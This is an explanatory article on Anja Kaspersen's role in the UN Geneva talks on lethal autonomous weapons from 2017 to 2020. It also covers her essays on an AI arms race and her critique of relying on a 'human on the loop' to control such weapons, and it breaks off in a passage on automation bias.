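# Anja Kaspersen on AI and weapons: the UN disarmament office in Geneva and the writing before and after it

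## The Geneva disarmament office and the first formal talks on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2020

Anja Kaspersen is a former Norwegian diplomat who works on new technology, security and ethics. In 2017 she became director of the Geneva Branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN secretariat that supports disarmament talks. That November, governments began their first formal talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the UN's name for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Kaspersen's branch provided the secretariat for these talks.

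*Anja Kaspersen*, a speaker's biography from the Swiss conference Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), covers her earlier career. She worked on national security and peace operations for the Norwegian government and ran the UN programme at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. She then became senior director for geopolitics and international security at the World Economic Forum, and after that she led work on new technologies and strategic engagement for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, before joining the UN disarmament office (UNODA). According to the Carnegie Council's *Anja Kaspersen*, she was later a senior fellow at the council, a New York ethics institute, where she co-chaired the Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI). She was also a director at the IEEE, the world's largest technical professional organisation.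 Kaspersen had published essays on AI and weapons in 2016, before she joined UNODA. When she spoke at the UN, she was usually reading out a message from her superior.

### What the talks were about

States did not agree on a definition of LAWS in these years. Mary Wareham (2018) wrote *Report on Activities*, an account of the first formal meeting, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. She noted that several governments had brought their own definitions. Norway defined LAWS as weapons that can "search for, identify, and engage targets using lethal force without human intervention".

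The definition of an autonomous weapon would determine what a ban covered. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists descriptions that delegations put forward. One covered any system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Another covered only a system with no human control after activation and no place in the chain of command. An army would lose little from a ban on the second kind, since few commanders want a weapon that takes no orders. A ban using the broader description could cover weapons that armies already had, and delegations argued about close-in weapons, the defensive guns that automatically fire at incoming targets within set limits. Some held that no existing weapon was under discussion, while others thought that the weapons in question were already in service.

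Three phrases for the human role recur throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard. It requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to answer for it. In an April 2018 statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) interpreted the standard strictly, saying that people must control the selection and engagement of targets in each individual attack.

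The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars and engineers that belongs to the campaign, found the "loop" vocabulary too crude because someone who presses "approve" with no time to check the target still counts as in the loop. The same statement (ICRAC, 2018) made what it called a pedantic point, though a fair one, that a lethal autonomous weapons system under meaningful human control would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

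### The office and its two forums

UN Geneva describes the Geneva Branch as a support service for disarmament treaties and conferences. The branch houses the small units that run meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It is also the secretariat of the Conference on Disarmament (CD), a separate body with a different membership.

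The Conference on Disarmament (CD), which dates from 1979 and has 65 member states, is the UN's standing forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. Its agenda mainly covers nuclear weapons, outer space and new weapons of mass destruction. It decides everything by consensus. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* explains that this rule covers procedure as well as substance, so any member can veto both the start of work and its result. Each year the members must first agree on a programme of work, and they generally fail. The CD has not produced a treaty since its negotiations on a nuclear test ban in the mid-1990s.

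Apart from the pandemic, 2020 was typical in this respect. The Conference on Disarmament (2020) reported 25 formal plenary meetings, proposals from its Algerian and Argentine presidents, and no consensus on a programme. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Adopts Annual Report* (2021), the Conference's Secretary-General, Tatiana Valovaya, told members in January 2021 that they had the knowledge and worthy subjects but lacked the political will to build on them. She was right about political will, but the consensus rule also matters because it lets any one of the 65 members block the others.

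The head of UNODA's Geneva Branch also serves as Deputy Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament (CD), so Kaspersen's two titles belonged to one job. The Secretary-General is the director-general of the UN's Geneva office. The deputy makes sure the conference has its documents, advice and staff. Member states take turns holding the presidency, which steers the debates.

The CCW, by contrast, is a general treaty, concluded in 1980, with separate protocols that each restrict a kind of weapon. States can address a new weapon by negotiating a new protocol without changing the rest. There are five so far. Supporters of a ban on LAWS usually cite the 1995 protocol, which outlawed blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them. An earlier group of governmental experts did the preparatory work for that protocol.

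Autonomous weapons came to the CCW from the UN's human rights work. Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised them in a 2013 report. Angela Kane, who then headed UNODA as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that she pressed governments to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee. Sixteen countries there supported taking it up under the CCW. The treaty's members then told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

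The move brought in the military powers and a consensus rule much like the CD's, under which a text passes only if no state objects. A government can block a proposal without winning an argument or finding allies, by objecting until the others delete the disputed sentence or run out of time. Earlier, states that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines, and later cluster munitions, could not get agreement in the CCW and concluded their treaties elsewhere.

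### 2017: five days instead of ten

Informal meetings drew 87 states in 2014, 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) report on the April 2018 talks. In December 2016 the CCW's members made the talks formal by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They gave it ten days in 2017 and appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, to chair it. Most of the "experts" were government officials.

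Half of the ten days of talks did not take place. Dues from the participating states fund CCW meetings, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's annual meeting shows that an April session was possible only if the money was in order by 1 March. The money was not in order by then, so Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who presided over the CCW that year, postponed the session to August and then cancelled it. Wareham reports that Brazil owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid later in the year, which allowed the second session to go ahead, and called for a ban at that session.

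Gill opened the meeting on 13 November 2017, and 86 countries took part over the week. Kaspersen, whom Wareham calls the new director, spoke next on behalf of Izumi Nakamitsu, Kane's successor as High Representative. UN Geneva's recording log, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), times the director's turn at one minute and sixteen seconds. Kaspersen was delivering a message for an absent superior as part of her job, so the statement is not evidence of her own views. A month earlier, Nakamitsu had told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that rapid advances in AI should sustain the momentum for formal talks in the CCW, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* reports.

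The split that shaped the next three years was visible within that first week. The Non-Aligned Movement, with more than 100 member states, asked for negotiations on new law. Brazil and Iraq supported a ban during the general debate, and Uganda followed on the Thursday, bringing the campaign's list of states in favor to 22. The United States and the United Kingdom called a ban premature, Israel cited the "futuristic nature" of the weapons, and Russia and Turkey were also opposed. As a compromise, France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct, both non-binding.

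Gill had also arranged panels of outside specialists. Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind affirmed its support for a ban. Two speakers thought inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry. Delegates from Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned a panellist's claim that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians.

At about seven on the Friday evening, states adopted a report that committed them to little. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, they agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, including LAWS, that states remain responsible for what they deploy, and that the talks should not hamper civilian research, because the technology is dual-use (made for civilian purposes but usable in weapons). Most delegations complained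 about the lack of ambition. Gill replied that from a national perspective he shared the disappointment.

The CCW's annual meeting followed within days, and Kaspersen had a larger part in it. The members confirmed her as Secretary-General of the meeting, the senior secretariat post. She delivered another message from Nakamitsu. Then, speaking in her own capacity as director, she gave a presentation with the UN's finance chief in Geneva on the CCW's financial situation and its unpaid bills. The members adopted new rules on budgets and contributions. They gave the GGE ten days in 2018 but made the dates depend on funding. They could not agree on a revised agenda for the meeting, so they used the version from August.

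### 2018: ten principles and no mandate

The GGE met twice in 2018, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. Gill opened both sessions, and Kaspersen then addressed each on Nakamitsu's behalf. By April the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban, including China, which in November 2017 had opposed any action at that stage. The count combined different positions, since China called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous weapons, not on their development.

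In April the discussion shifted from the weapons themselves to the people who develop and use them. Gill showed a diagram, known as the "sunrise slide", of the points at which people can exert control over a weapon. After the August revisions these ran from political direction before development begins, through research, testing and deployment, to use and later assessment. Some delegations preferred this approach to a "silver bullet" such as the human in the loop. They held that a programmer who limits where a weapon may operate exercises control, as does the officer who decides when to launch it. The drawback is that spreading control over a weapon's whole life can leave nobody in control at the moment of attack, which was the moment the campaign cared about. Supporters answered that accountability applies at every stage.

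In August the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In summary, they hold that:

- the law of armed conflict applies fully to LAWS;
- people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine;
- weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control;
- states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon;
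- developers should consider hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists;
- risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment;
- states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law;
- policy should not anthropomorphise the technology;
- nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses;
- the CCW is an appropriate place for the work.

Several items on the list restate law that already bound the states concerned. The list refers to human responsibility but uses the word "control" only in the military phrase "command and control". It does not include the demand that a person control each attack. States also affirmed the whole list without prejudice to later discussions, so no government gave anything up by accepting it.

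Delegates considered several proposals for what to do next. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would secure human control over the critical functions of weapons. Others preferred a political declaration, or practical work on reviewing new weapons and sharing good practice. Some thought existing law was enough. In April, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had already rejected negotiating new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018).

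*U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) reports that in August, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States rejected both a prohibition and a non-binding declaration. Joshua Dorosin, a legal adviser at the US State Department, told the group that negotiating either would be premature. Klare attributes the American position to a general dislike of constraints and a wish to lead in military AI. In its working papers, the United States instead argued that autonomy could bring humanitarian benefits. Klare adds that nearly every country in the room opposed deploying fully autonomous weapons. A majority vote might have produced a text, but the group needed consensus and could only agree to recommend meeting for another ten days.

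At the CCW's annual meeting that November, Russia alone held out for less time, and the 2019 talks shrank from ten days to seven. The Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018) reproduces the campaign press release that gives this account, and the campaign was hardly neutral about Russia. By then it counted 28 states in favor of a ban.

### 2019 and 2020

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a Macedonian diplomat, took over as chair for sessions in March and August 2019, where delegations took familiar positions. *UN GGE on LAWS*, Digital Watch's summary of one morning's debate, reports that delegates discussed whether new law was necessary, while the United States maintained that existing law covered these weapons and that the technology could strengthen compliance with that law.

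The year's talks produced an eleventh guiding principle, that interaction between people and machines should ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. This interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. The principle summarizes the idea behind the sunrise slide, and again does not require human control over each attack. The CCW's members endorsed all eleven principles in November 2019.

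The pandemic disrupted the talks in 2020. The GGE met for five days in September, with some delegates in the room and others on video, and discussed how to put the principles into practice. A second week, planned for November, did not take place that year. By then, three years of formal talks had produced eleven principles but no negotiating mandate.

### What a secretariat director can influence

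The UN later advertised the headship of the Geneva Branch. UN Talent's *Chief of Service, Political Affairs*, a jobs-site copy of the notice, lists the holder's duties as supervising the servicing of treaty meetings, overseeing reports, preparing budgets, recruiting staff, giving political advice and serving as Deputy Secretary-General of the CD. These duties carry real but modest influence. In the winter of 2017 to 2018, the CCW's officeholders tried to bring the first GGE session of 2018 forward to February, but had to return to April once Gill had checked on rooms and finances. A secretariat can also shape what delegates read before they meet. UNODA published *Perspectives on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a collection of five viewpoints, in time for the first GGE meeting.

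The director has no vote and cannot propose a rule or overcome an objection. Gill, an ambassador, presented the draft report in 2017 and took responsibility for the summary of the 2018 debates. More junior UNODA officials, Marco Kalbusch and then Mélanie Gerber, served as secretary of the group in 2018. Even António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did not persuade the states that opposed a prohibition. He offered in May 2018 to help states draw up binding arrangements, and in March 2019 he told the GGE that machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law" (United Nations, *Secretary-General's message to Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2019).

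Kaspersen's public interventions were consistent with the limits of her post. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2018)* lists five statements she delivered for Nakamitsu that year, at the two GGE sessions, the annual meetings on the CCW and the Biological Weapons Convention, and a European Union conference. UN Geneva's log for the morning of 14 November 2017, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), does not list her as a speaker. In March 2019, Michael Møller, then head of the UN in Geneva, delivered Guterres's opening message, according to the United Nations' *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*. There is little evidence of her part in the later sessions. Documents of this kind would not record advice to a chair or a private conversation with a delegation, so they cannot show how much influence she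 had behind the scenes.

The dates of Kaspersen's tenure are known only roughly. A conference programme from the United Nations (2017) lists Kalbusch as temporarily in charge of the branch on 4 July 2017, which suggests that Kaspersen arrived later that year. UN Geneva's *Annexes* to its 2019 report list her in the senior management team. The CD's report of 18 September 2020 still names her as its Deputy Secretary-General, three days before that year's GGE session opened. The oldest item on her Carnegie Council page dates from April 2021, so she probably left the UN in the seven months between.

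## Essays and talks on an AI arms race, 2015 to 2020

Before joining the UN, Kaspersen wrote three essays on AI and weapons for the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The Forum published them with a note that the opinions were the authors' own.

The earliest essay was *The dark side of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which Kaspersen wrote for the World Economic Forum in November 2015 with Espen Barth Eide, later Norway's foreign minister. They argued that treaties and deterrence between states could restrain large-scale destruction when it required an army or a big organisation, but new technology was putting the same capacity within reach of much smaller groups. They also argued that if autonomous weapons fought each other, a software upgrade or a hack could reverse the balance of power overnight. The weapons would have to behave unpredictably to beat an opponent,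 and might then surprise their own makers.

Eide and Kaspersen wondered whether the world could find a "MAD 2.0", a successor to mutually assured destruction. Under that Cold War balance, neither side attacked because both would perish. It had worked among a handful of powers, but Eide and Kaspersen feared that a larger number would undermine it. They thought industry might have to lead where governments could not agree, and they asked for a forum where companies and states could discuss the risks. Kaspersen built on all of these ideas in a solo essay seven months later.

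### A weapon that needs only narrow AI

In *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race*, published in June 2016, Kaspersen asked readers to imagine a machine made from a gun, a small drone, a good camera and a face-recognition program. It would fly over a crowd, look for particular faces and shoot the people it recognised. The program would need to be only slightly better than the best available at the time. Kaspersen took the example from a survey of AI researchers. The machine required only narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of task and cannot apply its understanding to others, so people were wrong to put off worrying about AI weapons until superintelligence was near.

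Specialists disagreed about how close such weapons were. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that arms control experts spoke of 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. Kaspersen in effect sided with the roboticists, who were much closer to the truth. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues describe the Kargu-2 as able to pick out individuals by facial recognition. They cite at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest that they can attack individual people autonomously, but add that makers and governments are often vague about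 whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. The components have come together as Kaspersen expected, but it is less certain that a machine has yet hunted a named person without anyone approving the shot.

AI drones have since become common in the war in Ukraine. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, described a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported that by October 2026 both armies were using AI-powered drones and President Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. His warning implies that people still led those decisions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise described the war as bringing full autonomy closer.

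Kaspersen's essay placed superintelligence perhaps "many decades in the future, if it is possible at all". That estimate now looks too long. By late 2026 prominent forecasters and heads of AI companies expected systems that match or surpass the best human experts within a few years. Those forecasts could be wrong. The case for worrying about narrow AI never depended on the longer estimate, though the essay's order of priorities did. Kaspersen allowed that the question of how to give a highly capable machine human values might still be academic for policy-makers, but also quoted scientists who thought ignoring it could be a historic mistake. The shorter forecasts make it hard to call the question academic.

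### The dispute over a ban

Kaspersen thought two confusions hindered the debate on LAWS. People mixed up platforms, such as drones, with the weapons they carry, and narrow tasks with open-ended missions. An order to find and destroy armoured vehicles moving within a given area is a narrow task, whereas an order to "win the war" leaves the machine to interpret what that means. Kaspersen's clearest example of a system already in use was the Harpy, an Israeli drone with the narrow task of searching an area for enemy radars, whose positions are unknown at launch, and diving into any it finds.

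The essay appears to be mistaken in saying that the UN Human Rights Council had called for a moratorium on developing LAWS, an error that made official support for a halt look stronger than it was. The call came from Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur (an independent investigator), whose 2013 report first brought the subject before governments. Heyns wrote that the Council "should call on all States" to declare national moratoria on testing, producing and using the weapons. The Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013, and *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the disarmament group Article 36, records what 24 states said. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium, and only Britain rejected it. Others wanted more discussion, some of them in an arms control forum. The account mentions no decision by the Council. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research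 institute, also credits UN special rapporteurs and civil society with raising the alarm first.

Kaspersen did not call for a ban and saw little support for one among governments. The essay gave two reasons for their reluctance. The first was that if nobody could stop a group like ISIS from building killer robots, states would want to understand the technology themselves. The second was that soldiers are expensive, often the largest item in a defence budget, so swarms of small robots could save a great deal of money. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a state can study a weapon and prepare defences against it without fielding it. The second is still valid, although saving money is only part of the appeal. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* adds that autonomous weapons can keep working when the enemy cuts the radio link, and can fill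 gaps where an army is short of people. Ukraine has both problems in its war against a larger enemy.

Kaspersen also reported a moral case for the weapons, without adopting it. Robots could spare soldiers from death and trauma. If software became better than well-trained soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, commanders might even have a duty to hand over the decision. But leaders may start wars more readily when they are sending machines, and the technology will eventually reach people who don't care about civilians.

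Supporters of autonomous weapons count the civilians who die in each attack, while opponents also count the attacks. A weapon that halves the deaths per attack saves nobody if armies then attack twice as often. Russell's article in Issues in Science and Technology makes a similar reply to the American and British claim that autonomy protects civilians. That claim assumes that armies will use the new weapons much as they use piloted drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that civilian casualties will not rise, but still expect more wars because a government that loses few soldiers loses less political support at home. Neither side can yet quantify how much more often states would fight, and the moral argument depends heavily on that.

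### Why the race might be unstable

Kaspersen saw signs of an emerging arms race in American and Chinese spending on AI and robotics, a Russian humanoid military robot, and the US "third offset" strategy, a plan to stay ahead through technology. The essay argued that such a race would probably be less stable than the nuclear stand-off. Deterrence requires each side to foresee roughly how the other will respond, but AI researchers found it hard to predict how two AI systems would interact. An enemy might also use a purpose-built virus to corrupt a weapon's objectives remotely.

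That November, Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones made the argument more concrete in *10 trends for the future of warfare* by considering nuclear submarines. A country that fears a surprise nuclear attack keeps some of its missiles hidden at sea, so it can still retaliate if the attacker destroys everything on land. This second-strike capability removes most of the temptation to strike first. The three writers asked what would happen if swarms of undersea drones could track and disable the submarines. An attacker might then hope to escape retaliation.

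An attacker would need an extremely reliable drone swarm to disable every submarine before any could fire. Suppose four submarines are at sea and the swarm has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each one. It would get all four about 66 per cent of the time, leaving a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to fire. Few governments would accept those odds in peacetime. But the drones could make a crisis more dangerous well before they could reliably find a submarine, because the submarines' owner may not know how good the swarm is and may feel pressure to fire while it still can. Kaspersen and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that even the perception of a shift towards attack could increase the incentive for aggression. They also noted that a country with a temporary lead may want to use it before a rival catches up.

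The same essay attributed the slow progress on LAWS to disagreement among experts over whether the weapons would favour the attacker or the defender, and therefore whether they would deter wars or escalate them. Until that was clearer, states would not know what they were giving up.

The later talks only partly support this. In 2017 and 2018 the states that blocked a treaty mostly gave other reasons, such as that existing law was enough. Uncertainty can also make an agreement easier to reach, since a state that does not know whether it will win a race has some reason to call it off. Kaspersen and colleagues were closer to the truth when they remarked in passing that a government's position may depend on whether it sees itself as a master or a victim of the technology. Russell had a similar experience when he addressed the Geneva talks in 2015 and warned that autonomous weapons could become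 cheap weapons of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and British were not, and he suspected that they wanted to keep their military lead.

Arms-race language has since been used as a sales argument as well as a warning. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Benjamin Tallis of the defence company Helsing says democracies are in an AI arms race they must not lose. Kaspersen, who spoke at the same event, had by then grown warier of the phrase. In an earlier Carnegie Council podcast, she had cautioned against applying ideas of arms races and deterrence to AI.

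### Private companies and small groups

During the Cold War, military research often came before civilian products. Kaspersen thought AI had reversed the order. Delivery companies were improving small drones, shops wanted face recognition, and the best engineers were leaving military work for better pay. *10 trends* said that private companies had invested more in AI research in five years than governments had since the field began. It also said that Uber had hired away a team of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, which wrecked their project for the US defence department.

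Kaspersen concluded that criminal gangs and terrorists would sooner or later find it trivially easy to build assassination drones, because anyone could buy the parts of a weapon off the shelf. She also concluded that armies that had lost their engineers would be less able to test what they bought.

The premise was right. In *Trusting AI*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2023) said that expertise on AI lies mostly in industry and universities, whereas expertise on the atomic bomb lay within the defence department. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets with a commercial computing module from the American company Nvidia. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the key players in the Ukrainian army's adoption of AI, and describes the army's partnership with the data company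 Palantir as beneficial to both.

There is less evidence for the prediction about gangs and terrorists. The companies in these accounts work with a national army, and in Ukraine the main users are two armies. The Kargu in Libya was a factory-made military weapon that reached a country under a UN arms embargo. That is alarming, but it is a different problem from a gang building a drone in a garage. So far, private companies' lead in research has helped states that can work with them.

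Russell has suggested why small groups might not bother with autonomous drones. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that someone with a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands, when there are not enough pilots. Russell was himself behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny face-recognising drones, much like the one in Kaspersen's essay, carry out mass killings. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, more harshly dismissed the film's terrorist swarms as science fiction in an op-ed reposted by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Neither objection rules out a single assassination, which needs no swarm.

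Russell also disagreed with Kaspersen about who would accept an unreliable weapon. Kaspersen supposed that legitimate armies might hold back a technology that was only 80 per cent ready, while ISIS would happily use it. Russell considered 80 per cent perfectly adequate by military standards, since an army could send three weapons instead of one. If their failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. But sending three weapons also raises the risk of hitting the wrong person, so Kaspersen's distinction between armies that answer for their mistakes and groups that do not is still somewhat relevant.

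### A forum, soft governance and the chemical weapons model

Kaspersen proposed a new global platform to monitor AI and other emerging technologies and make recommendations about their effects on international security. Both states and companies would belong to it. Inventors would be open about what their products could do, even if they had never thought of them as weapons. The platform would also collect knowledge and good practice and identify gaps in existing efforts. It would teach officials about the technology, because Kaspersen thought few of them understood what start-ups were building.

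For the rules themselves, the essay drew on Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, two scholars of technology governance. (Wallach later led the AIEI with Kaspersen.) They favoured soft governance, meaning industry initiatives, laboratory standards, testing and certification, and insurers' conditions. They argued that laws are slow, national and tend to cover one field each, while technology moves quickly across borders and the worst dangers often arise where fields meet. Kaspersen found the argument promising but accepted that soft rules are hard to enforce, so hard law and regulators would still be needed to prevent serious harm. *10 trends* again called for both soft governance and hard law.

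Soft rules work well for drone manufacturers that need insurance and a certificate, because they will listen to insurers and certifiers. The gangs and terrorists whom Kaspersen feared most will ignore such rules, though the rules could still make it harder for them to obtain parts if manufacturers cooperate. The essay did not say which hard laws should deal with the rest of the problem, or how states that could not agree on a treaty would agree on those laws.

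Kaspersen proposed the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s as a model. Its negotiators had to reconcile business interests with testing, verification and a system in which companies declare relevant breakthroughs themselves. Ban advocates cite the same treaty as evidence that a ban can work. Russell told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make and the recipes are online, yet nobody mass-produces them, because the treaty bans them and industry helps to enforce it. A chemical company cannot simply ship 500 tonnes of a suspicious ingredient to a stranger. Drone makers could likewise check their customers and report large orders. Kaspersen predicted that any AI capability that can become a weapon will become one. Even if a few people still build such a weapon, a ban can do much good by keeping it scarce.

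Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think the weapons will inevitably spread and that restricting AI hardware and software would be futile. Their objection is stronger against controls on chips, which have many civilian uses, than against a duty to report an order for ten thousand armed drones.

Software is harder to verify, as Kaspersen had warned. The German physicist Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can attack under remote control or autonomously, depending on its program. Even if an inspector found a harmless program, the owner could replace it an hour later. Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself.

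Altmann instead proposes checking after an attack whether a person was in control. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw and did, and the weapon records when it fired. The army keeps both recordings. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from each one, and changing even a single bit of the recording would change the code. An international inspectorate collects the codes, which reveal nothing about the battle. Months later it asks for the recordings of some attacks and recalculates the codes. If they match, nobody has altered the recordings since, and inspectors can see whether a person was in control. Altmann says that the scheme still needs testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. It also covers only armies that join a treaty and keep the records, so it would complement Russell's checks on sales.

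The larger obstacle is political. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, and that independent inspection has declined for thirty years. Its researchers place the Chemical Weapons Convention in a golden age of verified treaties between the 1970s and the 1990s. Kaspersen and Russell both took their model from that period, when governments were much more willing to let inspectors in.

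### Talks during the UN years

At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2018, Kaspersen, by then at UNODA, said that AI could serve disarmament, a point the essays had hardly touched. According to *Why disarmament sits at the intersection between technology and security*, a news item from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, she said that AI could help with verification, detection, tracing and risk mitigation because it can assess large amounts of data, and that much of this potential was untapped. The item gives no examples. One might be software that, in a scheme like Altmann's, searches thousands of recordings for the few an inspector ought to watch.

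Kaspersen also found the discussion more mature than at the previous year's summit, with less hype and more willingness to talk about risks. Kaspersen returned to the 2016 theme of public understanding, saying that people should not regard the technology as beyond them and needed enough literacy to engage with it.

On 18 May 2018, Kaspersen read aloud a speech by Michael Møller, then head of the UN in Geneva. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Møller (2018) said that innovation was outpacing diplomacy, that governance could take no single form, and that industry and universities belonged in the discussion. All three ideas appear in the 2016 essay. But Kaspersen began with "I quote" and finished with "End quote", so the speech counts as Møller's view, even if the disarmament office helped draft it.

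Kaspersen also spoke at Applied Machine Learning Days, a Swiss conference, in 2019. The programme lists the talk, "Trusting AI and the Future of War", among sessions on why people trust AI systems and how attackers corrupt them, but does not summarise it. In January 2020 Kaspersen returned to the conference for a panel on how machine learning could support humanitarian work in war zones. Other speakers spoke in that afternoon's sessions on weaponised AI and human control.

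## Human control of weapons: the argument from 2021 on

After leaving the UN, Kaspersen disputed the idea, reassuring to many governments, that a person who watches an autonomous system can keep it under control. Kaspersen wrote *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) for the Carnegie Council with Kobi Leins, a researcher at King's College London who had published a book on new weapons and international law. They wrote that engineers had first used "in the loop" for a person who could halt a system, and that policymakers then adopted looser phrases, "on the loop" and even "nearby the loop", which placed people further from the machine. They thought relying on such a person to oversee a complex system could be disastrous.

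### Seven objections to the person on the loop

Two of the seven points concern understanding. The loop is the whole system, including its sensors, moving parts, data and software, and no single person understands all of it well enough to intervene meaningfully. A supervisor also cannot interact with running code. Few people have the skill to examine the code, and even fewer also have the security clearance.

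These two points set a rather high standard. A pilot can use an autopilot safely without reading its code, and a commander mostly needs to know what a weapon will do in given conditions. Testing can establish much of that. The objection is stronger when a weapon operates in conditions that nobody tested.

The third point is that people get bored and their attention wanders when they watch a largely autonomous machine for long, and that they tend to assume it will not fail.

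The fourth and fifth points are about time and distance. Many systems act too fast for anyone to challenge them. If the supervisor is far away, network delays leave even less time, and some of what the supervisor needs to know never reaches the screen. How much this matters depends on the weapon. A defensive gun firing at an incoming missile leaves its crew only seconds, while a drone that circles for an hour before attacking leaves time to get legal advice.

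The last two points concern the people involved. The "human" is usually a member of a small technical group who may not represent the people a system affects, and a company may ignore that person when money is at stake. As automation spreads, people also lose the skills they need to question it. A supervisor who almost never steps in gets almost no practice, but must then perform perfectly in an emergency.

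Kaspersen and Leins concluded that people should first ask whether automation suits the problem, and whether it is lawful and ethical. They also wanted experts from varied fields involved throughout a system's development and life, which they thought would achieve far more than having a person on the loop.

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Kaspersen and Leins gave Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, as their example of a person who did stop a machine. In 1983 his equipment warned of an American nuclear attack, and he judged that it had malfunctioned. They wrote that he had 30 minutes to decide, while today's systems decide in milliseconds.

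The outline is right, but some details are not. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. An intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to reach its target, but Petrov had only a few minutes to decide because the leadership would have needed the rest.

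Petrov also did not have what the essay calls "the power to override the system". He could neither launch missiles nor prevent a launch, and only advised people who advised those who could. He is therefore a poor example of a human in the loop, but he illustrates the essay's last two points well, because he knew the equipment's weaknesses and was willing to contradict it. Petrov later told interviewers that he had a civilian education, whereas his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The arrangement was a weak safeguard, because another officer on shift that night might well have reported an attack.

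### Attention and automation bias

Kaspersen's 2016 essay on an AI arms race had already warned that people who supervise automated systems lose alertness. Psychologists had known this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half-hour.

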